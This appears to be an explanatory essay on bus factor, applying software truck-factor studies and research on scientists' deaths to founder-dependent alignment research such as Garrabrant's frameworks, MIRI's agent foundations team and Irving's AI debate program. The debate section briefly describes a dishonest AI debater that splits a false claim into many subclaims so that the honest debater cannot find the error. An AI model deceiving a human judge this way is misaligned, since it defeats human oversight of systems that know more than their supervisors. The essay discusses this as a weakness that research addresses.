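# Bus factor and the fate of founder-dependent alignment research programs

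## What a bus factor is, and what a theoretical research program consists of

The bus factor (or truck factor) of a project is the smallest number of people whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The bus stands for anything that takes a person away, such as a new job, an illness, a change of interests or the end of a grant. Programmers first used the term about software, but it applies to any work that depends on what a few people know, including mathematical research. Some of the mathematical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, depends on very few people. This work consists of frameworks, which are sets of formal definitions and theorems meant to support further work. A framework often has one architect, the person who conceived it and set most of its research directions.

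The worry goes back at least to 1994, when Michael McLay of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the mailing list of the programming language Python what would happen if a bus hit its creator, Guido van Rossum. McLay had just attended a meeting where the main objection to Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, cite this as an early case of the problem they set out to measure. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, date the concept's first use in software engineering to about 2000, which looks a few years too late.

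### How the calculation works

The method of Avelino and colleagues starts from a project's version history, the record of who changed which file. After setting aside code from outside the project and merging the several accounts that one developer may have, it gives each developer a score on each file, the degree of authorship (DOA):

$$\text{DOA} = 3.293 + 1.098\,FA + 0.164\,DL - 0.321\,\ln(1 + AC)$$

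FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer made to the file, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Creating a file raises a developer's score by nearly as much as making seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score slowly because of the logarithm. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and exceeds three quarters of the highest score on that file. A file can have several authors, and "author" here means only someone who could probably maintain it.

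For example, if Ana created a file and changed it ten times, and Ben changed it five times, Ana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.321 ln 6, about 5.46. Ben scores 3.293 + 0.820 − 0.321 ln 11, about 3.34. That is 61% of Ana's score, so Ana is the only author. If Ben had made twenty changes, he would have scored 5.80 to Ana's 5.05, and both would count as authors.

Suppose the project has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 5, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Chloe of files 9 and 10. In the next stage, the algorithm removes whoever is an author of the most files, counts the files that still have an author, and repeats until fewer than half do.

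| Developers gone | Files that still have an author |
|---|---|
| nobody | 10 of 10 |
| Ana | 6 of 10 |
| Ana and Ben | 2 of 10 |

The truck factor is two. File 5 is still covered after Ana leaves because Ben is also an author of it. If Ana had been the only author of files 5 and 6, her departure would have left four files covered, and the truck factor would have been one. The count would not have stopped with exactly five files covered. Always removing the most prolific author is a shortcut, and when authors share files it can miss a smaller group whose departure would do the same damage.

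Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factors of 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 34% had a truck factor of one and another 31% had a truck factor of two. Linux, without its device drivers, had a truck factor of 57. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found a truck factor of one in 57% of 1,932 popular projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) used a cruder measure, the smallest number of developers who made half of a project's commits (recorded changes), and found that this number was one for 96.48% of 189.9 million projects.

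The 2016 study checked its results by surveying the projects' developers. Developers from 49 of the 58 projects with a clear answer agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found their main developers. Developers from only 30 of 57 agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. So the method is better at finding the central people than at telling whether anyone could replace them. It also treats all files as equally important, which can greatly change the result for some projects. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and two when it didn't.

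Bus factor estimates based on version history assume that whoever wrote a piece of code understands it. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that this no longer holds for AI-written code. A developer who merges an AI-written module gets credit for it in the version history whether or not they understood any of it, and no reweighting of the history can show whether they did. Wheeler's argument is conceptual and its prediction is still untested, but the distinction between writing something and understanding it is just as necessary for mathematics.

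### Agent foundations, MIRI and Scott Garrabrant

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents, beliefs, goals and decisions are, motivated by AI alignment. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), a practitioner's account, places the field somewhere between mathematics and science, because it studies a real-world phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair sees no use for experiments here and compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which predates computers. A long reply to the essay does not dispute the theorems, but objects that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything and that without experiments nobody can tell whether a formalism describes real agents. Another commenter answers that Turing machines and information theory began as this kind of thinking,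 and that most experiments also produce nothing useful.

Much of the work in this field came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its researchers did not all work on the same things, but they shared enough background to pass new ideas to each other quickly. MIRI changed its strategy in 2024, and its research now centres on its Technical Governance Team, which studies questions such as how countries could verify an international agreement on AI.

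Scott Garrabrant earned a doctorate in combinatorics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then joined MIRI. He developed three frameworks. Logical induction (2016) is a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Cartesian frames describe a world as the joint result of an agent's choice and its environment's choice. Finite factored sets, which he presented in 2021, are a theory of time and dependence. In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, he says he wants to reduce existential risk, therefore to align advanced AI, therefore to become less confused about agency, and therefore to build a theory of agents embedded in the environment they are optimizing. All three frameworks serve that last goal.

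### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Choosing well means finding the input *a* that maximizes some score *f*(*a*). Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a formal model of such a player. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

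Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she acts on. She has no fixed channels for input and output. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate model of it. She can reason about herself and change herself, and she consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant draw four subproblems from this:

- decision theory, which asks how to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the world;
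- embedded world-models, about reasoning with a model too small to contain the truth;
- robust delegation, about building a more intelligent agent that will still serve the builder's goals;
- subsystem alignment, about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly the ordinary view of choice can fail. An agent is a program whose only goal is to get as much money as possible, and it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own source code and the source code of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10.

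Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can prove this. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. More thinking does not help, because a longer search only makes the agent more certain to find the proof. Using probabilities does not easily solve the problem either, because an agent that is certain it will not take the $10 gives that action probability zero, and calculating what would follow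 from it means dividing zero by zero.

Each of Garrabrant's frameworks addresses part of Emmy's situation. An agent smaller than its world cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it needs probabilities for logical statements. The world also does not come already divided into an agent and an environment, and Cartesian frames are a way to divide it. Finite factored sets grew out of a puzzle about loops that Garrabrant described in an interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021). An agent's forecast of the outcome affects its choice, which affects the outcome. Garrabrant hoped to remove the loop by treating the forecast as a coarser version of the outcome that can come earlier in time.

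### The parts of a research program

A research program is a framework together with its open questions, its purpose and the people working on it. It has no version history, but one could still count the names on its papers. The dblp bibliography page *Scott Garrabrant* lists Garrabrant as the only author of a 2021 paper on finite factored sets and as one of six authors of a 2024 paper on factored space models. These counts are poor guides to what would happen if somebody left, because an author list does not distinguish people who can check a proof from people who know what to prove next.

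The computer scientist Peter Naur drew a similar distinction for software. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programmers know more than their code and documentation record: how the program corresponds to the part of the world it deals with, why each piece is as it is, and how to respond to a demand for change. When the team with this knowledge breaks up, Naur considers the program dead, even if it still runs and gives useful results. The death becomes visible when nobody can intelligently make a requested modification. A theorem can be in the same state, still true and still cited, after the last person who knew where it was leading has gone.

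Carried over to mathematics, Naur's distinctions suggest five parts, and some of them outlast a departure much better than others.

Proved results are the part of a research program most likely to survive a founder's departure. Anyone who knows Löb's theorem can check the five-and-ten argument without help from Demski or Garrabrant. If the definitions and proofs are formalized, meaning rewritten so that a computer can check every step, checking them doesn't require a trained reader.

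Definitions are also written down, but the reasons for them may not be. The five-and-ten agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry is a slight cheat, and they then present an agent without it. A newcomer who had only the agent's program would have to work out whether the asymmetry was the point of the example or incidental to it.

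*Embedded Agency* lists many open questions, including how to reason about actions one can prove one will not take, how to combine logic with probability, and what an agent should do when its goal turns out to use the wrong concepts. Outsiders can find problems to work on in such a list, but they cannot learn from it which questions are now tractable, or which ones somebody has already tried and found to be badly posed.

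Altair's critics and defenders are arguing about what a theory is for, which proofs do not settle. A researcher's purpose for a theory can also differ from the published one. Garrabrant told Filan that he planned to use finite factored sets quite differently from the published paper. The paper uses them to infer the order of events from probabilities, while Garrabrant expected to do almost entirely without probability.

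The remaining part of a research program is judgment about what to try next. When Garrabrant finished Cartesian frames, nothing in them was false, but he was dissatisfied because the framework assumed that the agent's choice and the environment's choice could vary independently. He wanted to derive that from something more basic, which led him to finite factored sets. Other people with the same theorems might not have been dissatisfied. In the interview, he says Demski took logical induction most seriously and built on it. Garrabrant himself thought it rested on a notion of time he did not yet understand, so he went back to look for one he did.

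One program can have several bus factors because its parts need different people. Imagine a framework whose proofs forty people can check, whose definitions five can safely extend, and whose next question only one can choose well. Its bus factor is forty for checking proofs but one for continued research, because that one person's departure would leave nobody to choose the next question well. The forty checkers are like Homebrew's recipe writers, who raise the total without making the core any safer.

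Nobody has measured these numbers for agent foundations, and the evidence is mostly testimony. Garrabrant expected colleagues at MIRI and many others in AI safety to pick up a new idea of his quickly and fairly well, which suggests that plenty of people could check it. He also said that he had spent the past year, when finite factored sets took shape, thinking largely by himself, and that the isolation had been good for the work. The framework's bus factor for choosing its next question was probably one in 2021. Logical induction depended less on one person, since Demski was already using it to pursue his own questions.

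## How often projects survive the loss of their main people

### Abandoned software

A project with a bus factor of one sometimes survives the loss of its key person. The best figures on how often somebody else takes over come from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change.

In their 2019 study of popular projects, Avelino and colleagues calculated each project's bus factor once a year and looked for detachments, when all of a project's key developers (the people counted in its bus factor) had stopped working on it. A developer counted as gone if their last recorded change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. A shorter limit would have caught too many people who were only taking a break. With a three-month limit, 62% of key developers would at some point have counted as gone and then come back, compared with 18% with a one-year limit. A project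 survived if at least one new person later did enough of the work to count as a key developer. In one surviving project, composer/satis, the two key developers made their last changes in August and December 2015, and a third person had become a key developer by January 2017.

Nourry and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 on a much larger and less select group of projects, using the same program to calculate truck factors. Both teams measured popularity by stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects.

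| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Drawn from | the 500 most starred projects in each of six programming languages | projects with at least 20 stars, 10 contributors and two years of history |
| Had a detachment | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived it | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |
| Recoveries that depended on one new person | 86% | 96% |

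Popularity probably explains only part of the gap between 16% and 90%. Under the 2019 rule, a developer counts as gone only if somebody else was still changing the project a year later, so a project that fell silent the day its only developer left is not counted as having lost anyone. Nourry and colleagues count anyone who made no changes for a year, so their figure includes these silent projects. The 2019 rule would also raise the survival rate, because all 315 projects that lost developers under it still had at least one other contributor. The 27% survival rate is probably the better guide to an ordinary project, and the 41% rate to a popular one that still has another contributor.

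The title of the 2024 paper calls it a myth that the loss of core developers is a critical issue. Its figures support the narrower claim that losing the original developers is normal. Nine projects in ten lost theirs, and 73% of those projects did not recover. Few of the failures look like finished projects that no longer needed developers. Avelino and colleagues read the descriptions of the 187 projects in their sample that did not survive and found only one described as feature-complete.

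The two studies found opposite patterns for age. Survivors in the 2019 sample were younger than the other projects when they lost their developers (a median of three years against four), while survivors in the 2024 sample were older. Each team offers a plausible explanation for its own result, so a framework's age is a poor guide to whether it will survive.

A successor is someone who takes over leading a project from its previous leader. In 52% of the projects that survived in the 2019 study, all the successors had contributed before the detachment, and in 41% all of them were newcomers. Of the recoveries, 64% happened within a year and only 2% in the fourth year. Projects without a successor still received a median of 126 further changes from minor contributors, compared with 505 in the projects that survived, so continued low-level activity is weak evidence that anyone is leading the work.

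### Why successors step in

Avelino and colleagues wrote to the new key developers of the surviving projects, and 33 replied. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 53%, was that they were using the software themselves. One had built it into his own products and decided to fix the bugs he kept running into. About a third wanted to contribute to open source, and only 16% mentioned keeping the project alive. Friendly and active owners or members helped most, according to 41%. The most common obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

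These answers suggest the hypothesis that other people will continue a theoretical framework after its creator leaves if it has users. A user is someone whose own research needs the framework and who gets stuck when a definition doesn't fit or a theorem is missing, not someone who only cites or admires it. If the hypothesis is right, logical induction, which Demski was already using for his own questions, should have been easier to continue without Garrabrant than a framework nobody else needed. The histories of the three frameworks are a small test of this.

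The survey is weak evidence for this because it reached only people whose projects survived. The 187 projects that failed were also among the most starred on GitHub, and many of them presumably had users too. Users may be necessary but not sufficient for finding a successor. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025), which analyzed 18,247 scientific software projects, provides some independent support. Infrastructure projects, on which other scientific software relies, lasted longest, and their longevity was correlated with having more downstream users, community involvement and government participation. This correlation doesn't show that users rescue projects, because good software would attract users and last longer even if they never did.

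Most of the abandoned open-source projects that Avelino and colleagues studied found no successor, even though anyone was legally free to continue them. They suspect that few people have all the time, skills and familiarity with the subject that taking over requires. One successor they surveyed thought the worry was misplaced, because people who want a program will add the features they need or maintain their own copy. The same could be said of mathematics, since nobody needs permission to prove the next theorem, but the necessary time, skills and familiarity are at least as scarce in agent foundations.

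### When eminent scientists die

For research itself, the closest evidence comes from economists who study what happens after a leading scientist dies. They use deaths because ordinary departures are hard to interpret. A scientist may leave a topic because it has few promising questions left, in which case the remaining researchers' output would have fallen anyway. A sudden death is unlikely to be related to the topic's prospects.

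Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The coauthors' yearly output, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% after the death and did not recover. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that this delay arises because it takes time to use up a star's last ideas and because biomedical grants usually run for three to five years. If theoretical work follows the same pattern, a framework could seem unaffected for some years after losing its founder.

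The coauthors seem to have lost mainly a source of ideas. Output fell by 12.2% among those whose topics overlapped most with the star's, while those at the same institution as the star did no worse than those elsewhere. Coauthors of stars with connections to grant-awarding panels did no worse either, which counts against the view that the stars mattered mostly for the money and favours they could arrange. The test does not cover every kind of influence, such as influence over journal editors.

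Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied 63 productive life scientists who died unexpectedly and the 9,263 pairs they formed with their coauthors. They found the scientists by looking for publication records that suddenly stopped, then used obituaries and other records to exclude retirements. They measured the similarity of each pair's expertise by the journals in which the two had published. Output weighted by journal impact fell only among the coauthors with the most similar expertise, by 18.3% relative to those at a middle distance. Si and Wang attribute this to the loss of knowledge that close colleagues share but never publish. The number of papers fell for both the closest coauthors (11.1%) and the most distant (13.5%), relative to the same middle group. Si and Wang think the distant coauthors lost a partner whose skills they could not replace.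 The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because a formal test could not rule out that the effect rises or falls steadily with distance.

All these results concern people who had worked with the star. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to the star's whole field, including people who had never worked with the star. They looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, they used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find closely related papers, and treated each group as a small subfield. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores, and the algorithm found 72 related papers. The comparison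 subfields came from similar papers by stars who were still alive. One comparison for Herskowitz's paper was a paper on hepatitis C from the same journal and year. In all, 3,076 subfields had lost a star and 31,142 served as comparisons. The stars' own papers were not counted, so their absence could not by itself lower the totals.

After a star died, papers by the star's former coauthors fell 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose 8.6%. The coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the smaller percentage rise among the others made up for the loss. Total output rose about 5%, which could be due to chance.

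Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. The number of their papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited earlier work in the subfield did not rise, while the number that cited none of it rose by about 14%. The number of papers that did not cite the star's work grew by about 16%, twice as much as the number that did.

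So the topic recovered, through people who mostly did not continue the star's approach. In agent foundations, the equivalent would be new researchers taking up the problem of agents embedded in their world without ever using Cartesian frames, so that the framework is lost but work toward its purpose continues. This need not be a bad result, since the newcomers in biology produced an unusual number of highly cited papers, but it differs from reviving a framework, which means producing new results on the framework's own questions.

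### From software and biology to theory

A theoretical framework can lie dormant, with open questions on which nobody is publishing new work, for much longer than a program can, because theorems stay true without maintenance while programs need repair as the systems around them change. A few scientific papers have come back into use after decades. But when an abandoned program breaks, a company that relies on it has to do something. That kind of need brought in over half of the surveyed software successors, and it is much weaker for a framework, since hardly anyone's daily work depends on the next theorem about finite factored sets. The nearest equivalent is research that depends on the framework, which is far rarer than daily use of a program.

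A project should also suffer less when its architect moves to another topic than when the architect dies, because people who move on can still answer questions and some come back. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) summarizes earlier findings that people leave open-source projects because they take a new job, lack time, lose interest, get too little support from peers or have trouble with the tools. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55% chance of returning. But losing a living collaborator can still do harm. *Filling the Gap*, a study of corporate research, cites evidence that people become less productive when they lose a collaborator to a visa denial as well as to a death.

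An architect who leaves by choice may do so because the framework has turned out to be less promising than it looked, and colleagues who know this have a good reason not to continue it. The economists studied deaths to avoid this complication, so their results do not apply directly to someone like Garrabrant, who left Cartesian frames because he was dissatisfied with one of its assumptions. If such a framework stays dormant, the cause may be lost knowledge or a sound, shared judgment that it is not worth continuing, and publication counts do not show which.

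A living architect might keep others away. In the 2019 study of deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered a field mainly when the star who died had been especially accomplished. Few of the 452 stars could have blocked anyone directly, since in their last five years only three sat on the panels that judge federal health research grants and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Data on deaths cannot show whether people are equally reluctant when the leading figure is alive but works on something else.

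The difference in scale matters most for newcomers. The subfields in the study were small, averaging about 76 papers each, and the literature on a single framework in agent foundations could be of similar size. But US medical schools and academic medical centres employed more than 200,000 faculty in 2015, so a small subfield could draw on many people with related training. The newcomers did not publish more overall but moved work from other topics, which is possible only if enough people are working on related topics. Entry was also weaker in subfields where people cited one another heavily or often wrote papers together, although these differences were not statistically significant. Agent foundations probably looks much like those subfields to outsiders, since it has its own vocabulary and a few researchers who share a background.

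Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics. They suggest that change may come more smoothly where people work alone or in very small groups. If so, it would be easier for a newcomer to take over a framework in agent foundations, but there would still be few people able to do so.

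## How the architects of agent foundations work came to stop

An architect can stop working on a framework by turning to a new question, leaving an employer or losing funding. These are easy to confuse because they sometimes happen together, but they have different effects. An architect who turns to a new question may keep the same job while work on the old framework stops. Garrabrant turned to new questions well before he left MIRI. An architect who changes employers may take the framework along. One who loses funding may want to continue but be unable to, and only in that case would a grant solve the problem.

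### Garrabrant's changes of question

| Date | What Garrabrant published |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Logical induction, with four coauthors |
| 2019 | *Embedded Agency*, with Demski |
| 2020 | Cartesian frames |
| First half of 2021 | Finite factored sets |
| 17 to 31 August 2021 | Three further posts on finite factored sets, the last of them on applications |
| 24 September 2021 | An announcement of papers on Cartesian frames and finite factored sets |
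| 17 October 2022 | Four posts on voting theory |
| 21 November to 21 December 2022 | Eight posts on geometric rationality |
| 15 April 2023 | A question about concave utility functions |
| 2024 | A paper on factored space models, with five coauthors |

The exact dates come from Garrabrant's list of posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. After September 2021 he published no research there for more than a year. When he resumed, he wrote about voting theory, particularly methods that pick a winner by weighted lottery.

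Garrabrant's next subject, geometric rationality, concerns how to take averages. The ordinary average of several values is their sum divided by their number. The geometric mean of $n$ values is the $n$th root of their product or, if the values $x_i$ have weights $p_i$ that add up to one, the product of all the $x_i^{p_i}$. Suppose one policy gives two people 1 and 9 units of welfare, and another gives them 4 each. The ordinary average favours the first policy, by 5 to 4. The geometric mean favours the second, by 4 to 3, because it falls sharply when anyone is left with very little. Garrabrant used the idea for compromises between people and between competing beliefs. As he acknowledged in the title of one post, *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*, it breaks the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the standard theory of rational choice.

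Garrabrant had moved on from logical induction by 2020 and from Cartesian frames by 2021. By October 2022, 20 months before he left MIRI, finite factored sets were no longer his main public subject. He didn't drop the older work completely. *Boundaries vs Frames*, a post from late October 2022, returns to frames, and the 2024 paper continues the work on finite factored sets, which are now called factored space models, as *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* notes. He had a salary and colleagues each time he changed direction, so more funding would probably not have kept him on any of the three frameworks.

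Posts are an incomplete record, because MIRI also did research that it kept private. Garrabrant's departure may have interrupted something he never published.

### MIRI's decision in 2024

MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the institute's senior leaders, had set up the team and sponsored it internally. As AI systems improved, both became more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available, and turned to other priorities. In the same newsletter, MIRI said its communications strategy was to persuade policymakers and the public of an urgent need to shut down frontier AI development.

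The agent foundations team's place at MIRI seems to have depended on its two sponsors, who were not doing its research and had been losing confidence for some time. In 2020 both still spent regular working hours on technical research. By 2023, according to a colleague, neither did, because neither knew of a promising enough research agenda. Other MIRI researchers were more hopeful, and the team kept going, with some interruptions as it went remote and its membership changed.

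MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would receive and administer money for the group, which would have no charity of its own. The group would have relied on donations earmarked for it, as AI Impacts, another research project, already did. The leaders concluded that parting ways made the most sense. They warmly praised the team's work but did not explain why they rejected the alternatives.

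In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), posted on 8 August, Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Taking part in the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took more of it afterwards. He had not secured any funding, so he had opened a Patreon account where readers could pay for his work directly.

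But he planned to continue roughly the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. In his main line of work, which he calls the Tiling Agents program, he studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety, and more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. He did want to work more openly. Secret research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback slowed it. He planned to write more for the public and to open some of his research calls to anyone. If he has done so, less of the program now depends on what he alone knows.

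### Whether MIRI should have kept the team

MIRI's stated reason for stopping was that research needing another decade to find the right definitions would come too late, however good it was, if AI systems far more capable than people might arrive within a few years. The record of alignment theory so far gives this some support. Even Sequent, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others launched in June 2026 to do more theoretical work, concedes that no nonprofit in the area has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

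Critics immediately objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if people do something with the extra time. MIRI was campaigning for a halt, and if it succeeded, agent foundations would have much longer to produce results, which would weaken the argument that time was too short. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The same person thought it good on balance that the field existed. This differs from the argument in the newsletter. If the leaders doubted the research itself, more time would not have changed their minds, and the disagreement is about the merits of the theory rather than when advanced AI will arrive.

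Some supporters of the team came to favour the split. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the theory should be ready for when AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, this supporter decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money and set their agendas without depending on leaders who had little hope for their work. Another person pointed out that funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics might pay for the research once it was separate. Both arguments depended on the team finding a new home.

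### What the team did next

Supporters of agent foundations work set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an organization that evaluates applications for wealthy donors. AFFINE reported that it had received only relatively small amounts and that the researchers were still likely to apply for funding separately. Early on, the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Some of their supporters did not mind, since researchers who set their own direction can follow whatever looks most promising to them.

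The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the grants it recommends. Those that clearly concern AFFINE or a former member of the team are:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | $203,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | none listed |

The 2026 grants in the table total about 1.1% of the $63.64 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in its main round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provided most of the 2026 money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest and had funded all of the 2025 grants.

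Sam Eisenstat, the former team member with the clearest funding, receives it through MIRI, which was the receiving charity for half of his 2025 grant and all of his 2026 grant. This looks very much like the fiscal sponsorship that MIRI's leaders decided against for the whole team in 2024. It suggests that sponsorship was workable, at least for one researcher with a donor. It doesn't necessarily mean that MIRI's leaders have become more hopeful about the field, because passing on somebody else's donation costs a charity little.

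Eisenstat's recent work is on condensation, a mathematical theory of concepts. Demski wrote a review, *Condensation*, to make it better known. He contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded. Condensation is about organizing information so that each question requires looking up only a little of it. Someone recording the temperatures in two neighbouring towns could save space by compressing both into a single string, but answering a question about one town may then mean decoding everything. They could instead store the regional temperature once, and each town's difference from it separately. A question about one town then requires two entries, and a question about the region requires one. The regional temperature is a latent variable, something nobody measured directly that explains what the measurements have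 in common. The theory treats concepts as variables of this kind. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski compares compression to mashing all the information together and condensation to sorting it into droplets.

Demski's second post came from conversations with Eisenstat, so at least two members of the team still exchange ideas without a shared employer. Someone else wrote *A summary of Condensation*, which also relates the theory to John Wentworth's work on natural latents, a similar attempt to explain which concepts a mind will form. Several people evidently understand condensation, but the work may still depend on one person to choose the next question.

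AFFINE has become mainly a training program. It held its first *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* in the Czech village of Hostačov from 28 April to 28 May 2026, with thirty participants. According to the organizers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, good mentors are too scarce to teach everyone, so participants mostly taught one another and used an app to offer explanations of particular topics. In the retrospective's composite account of a typical day, Demski gives a remote talk and a participant finds somebody to explain geometric rationality. The organizers told participants not to aim for anything they could make significant headway on within a month. Participants rated the seminar highly, but it is too early to tell whether any of them will take over a framework. AFFINE has since asked for money to prepare a second seminar and a longer fellowship, with its three core staff paying themselves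 the minimum wage for two months. It hopes eventually to build a hub to support several research organizations, which is closer to what the former MIRI team needed in 2024.

Demski, who was one of the seminar's mentors, is still doing research. The retrospective quotes him as finding that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 let him keep making progress in a way that earlier models had not. It is less clear who pays him. The fund's 2026 list does not name him, and its entry for AFFINE's technical research does not name the researchers supported.

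Even less is public about Garrabrant. Apart from the 2024 paper, there seems to be no public record of his work since he left MIRI, or of who employs or funds him. As of April 2025, his most recent LessWrong post was from April 2023. He is not among the mentors in the retrospective or the named recipients of the fund's 2026 grants. He may have private support, a job in another field or work he has chosen not to publish. His silence is weak evidence that he has stopped, since he had already been quiet on the forum for 14 months when he left MIRI.

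### Geoffrey Irving and AI debate

Irving has changed employers several times while continuing to work on the same idea. In 2018, at OpenAI, he and two colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides which made the better case. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so a judge could supervise systems that know far more than the judge. Irving later moved to DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

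He kept producing new results on debate. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving on prover-estimator debate, a new version of the method. It addresses a known weakness of debate, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many smaller ones that the honest debater cannot find the error with reasonable effort. The review also lists Brown-Cohen among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Irving's former employer. So Irving kept the program going after he left, and at least one researcher at Google DeepMind did too. The review also includes several debate papers by other groups, which suggests that debate's bus factor is now above one.

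Irving left AISI in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and founded Sequent with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Two weeks after the launch, they discovered that a friend's startup had the same name, and Irving announced that theirs would become Resolution. In its launch announcement, the organization said it planned to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and employ 40 to 80 people full-time within two years. The lower figure is 200 times Eisenstat's 2026 grant, though it was a goal and the money had not yet been raised.

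Debate is one of several lines of research in the plan, and the founders point to a problem that needs people from more than one line. Debate might be safe if both systems played perfectly, but that safety would be useless if training in practice never led them to play that way. Learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, might show which strategies training can reach. The founders want such specialists in the same building because they doubt separate organizations would share ideas often enough.

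Irving differed from Garrabrant partly in temperament, since Irving kept his question and Garrabrant repeatedly looked for a more basic one. There was also more demand for Irving's work. Debate is a way of training and supervising AI systems, so AI companies and a government institute had reasons to employ someone who worked on it. Agent foundations has far fewer such employers. Irving could therefore leave a job without leaving his program, whereas Demski, who also wanted to keep his question, had to look for funding.

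When an architect leaves and takes a program along, the old employer may suffer. Several members of AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million funding program called the Alignment Project, left with Irving. Resolution now depends heavily on its founder, to whom all its research directors will report, though its plan reduces this dependence somewhat by giving the directors substantial freedom over research and hiring. Agent foundations is one of the areas the founders would like to cover or share with other organizations, but what Resolution takes up will depend on which directors join.

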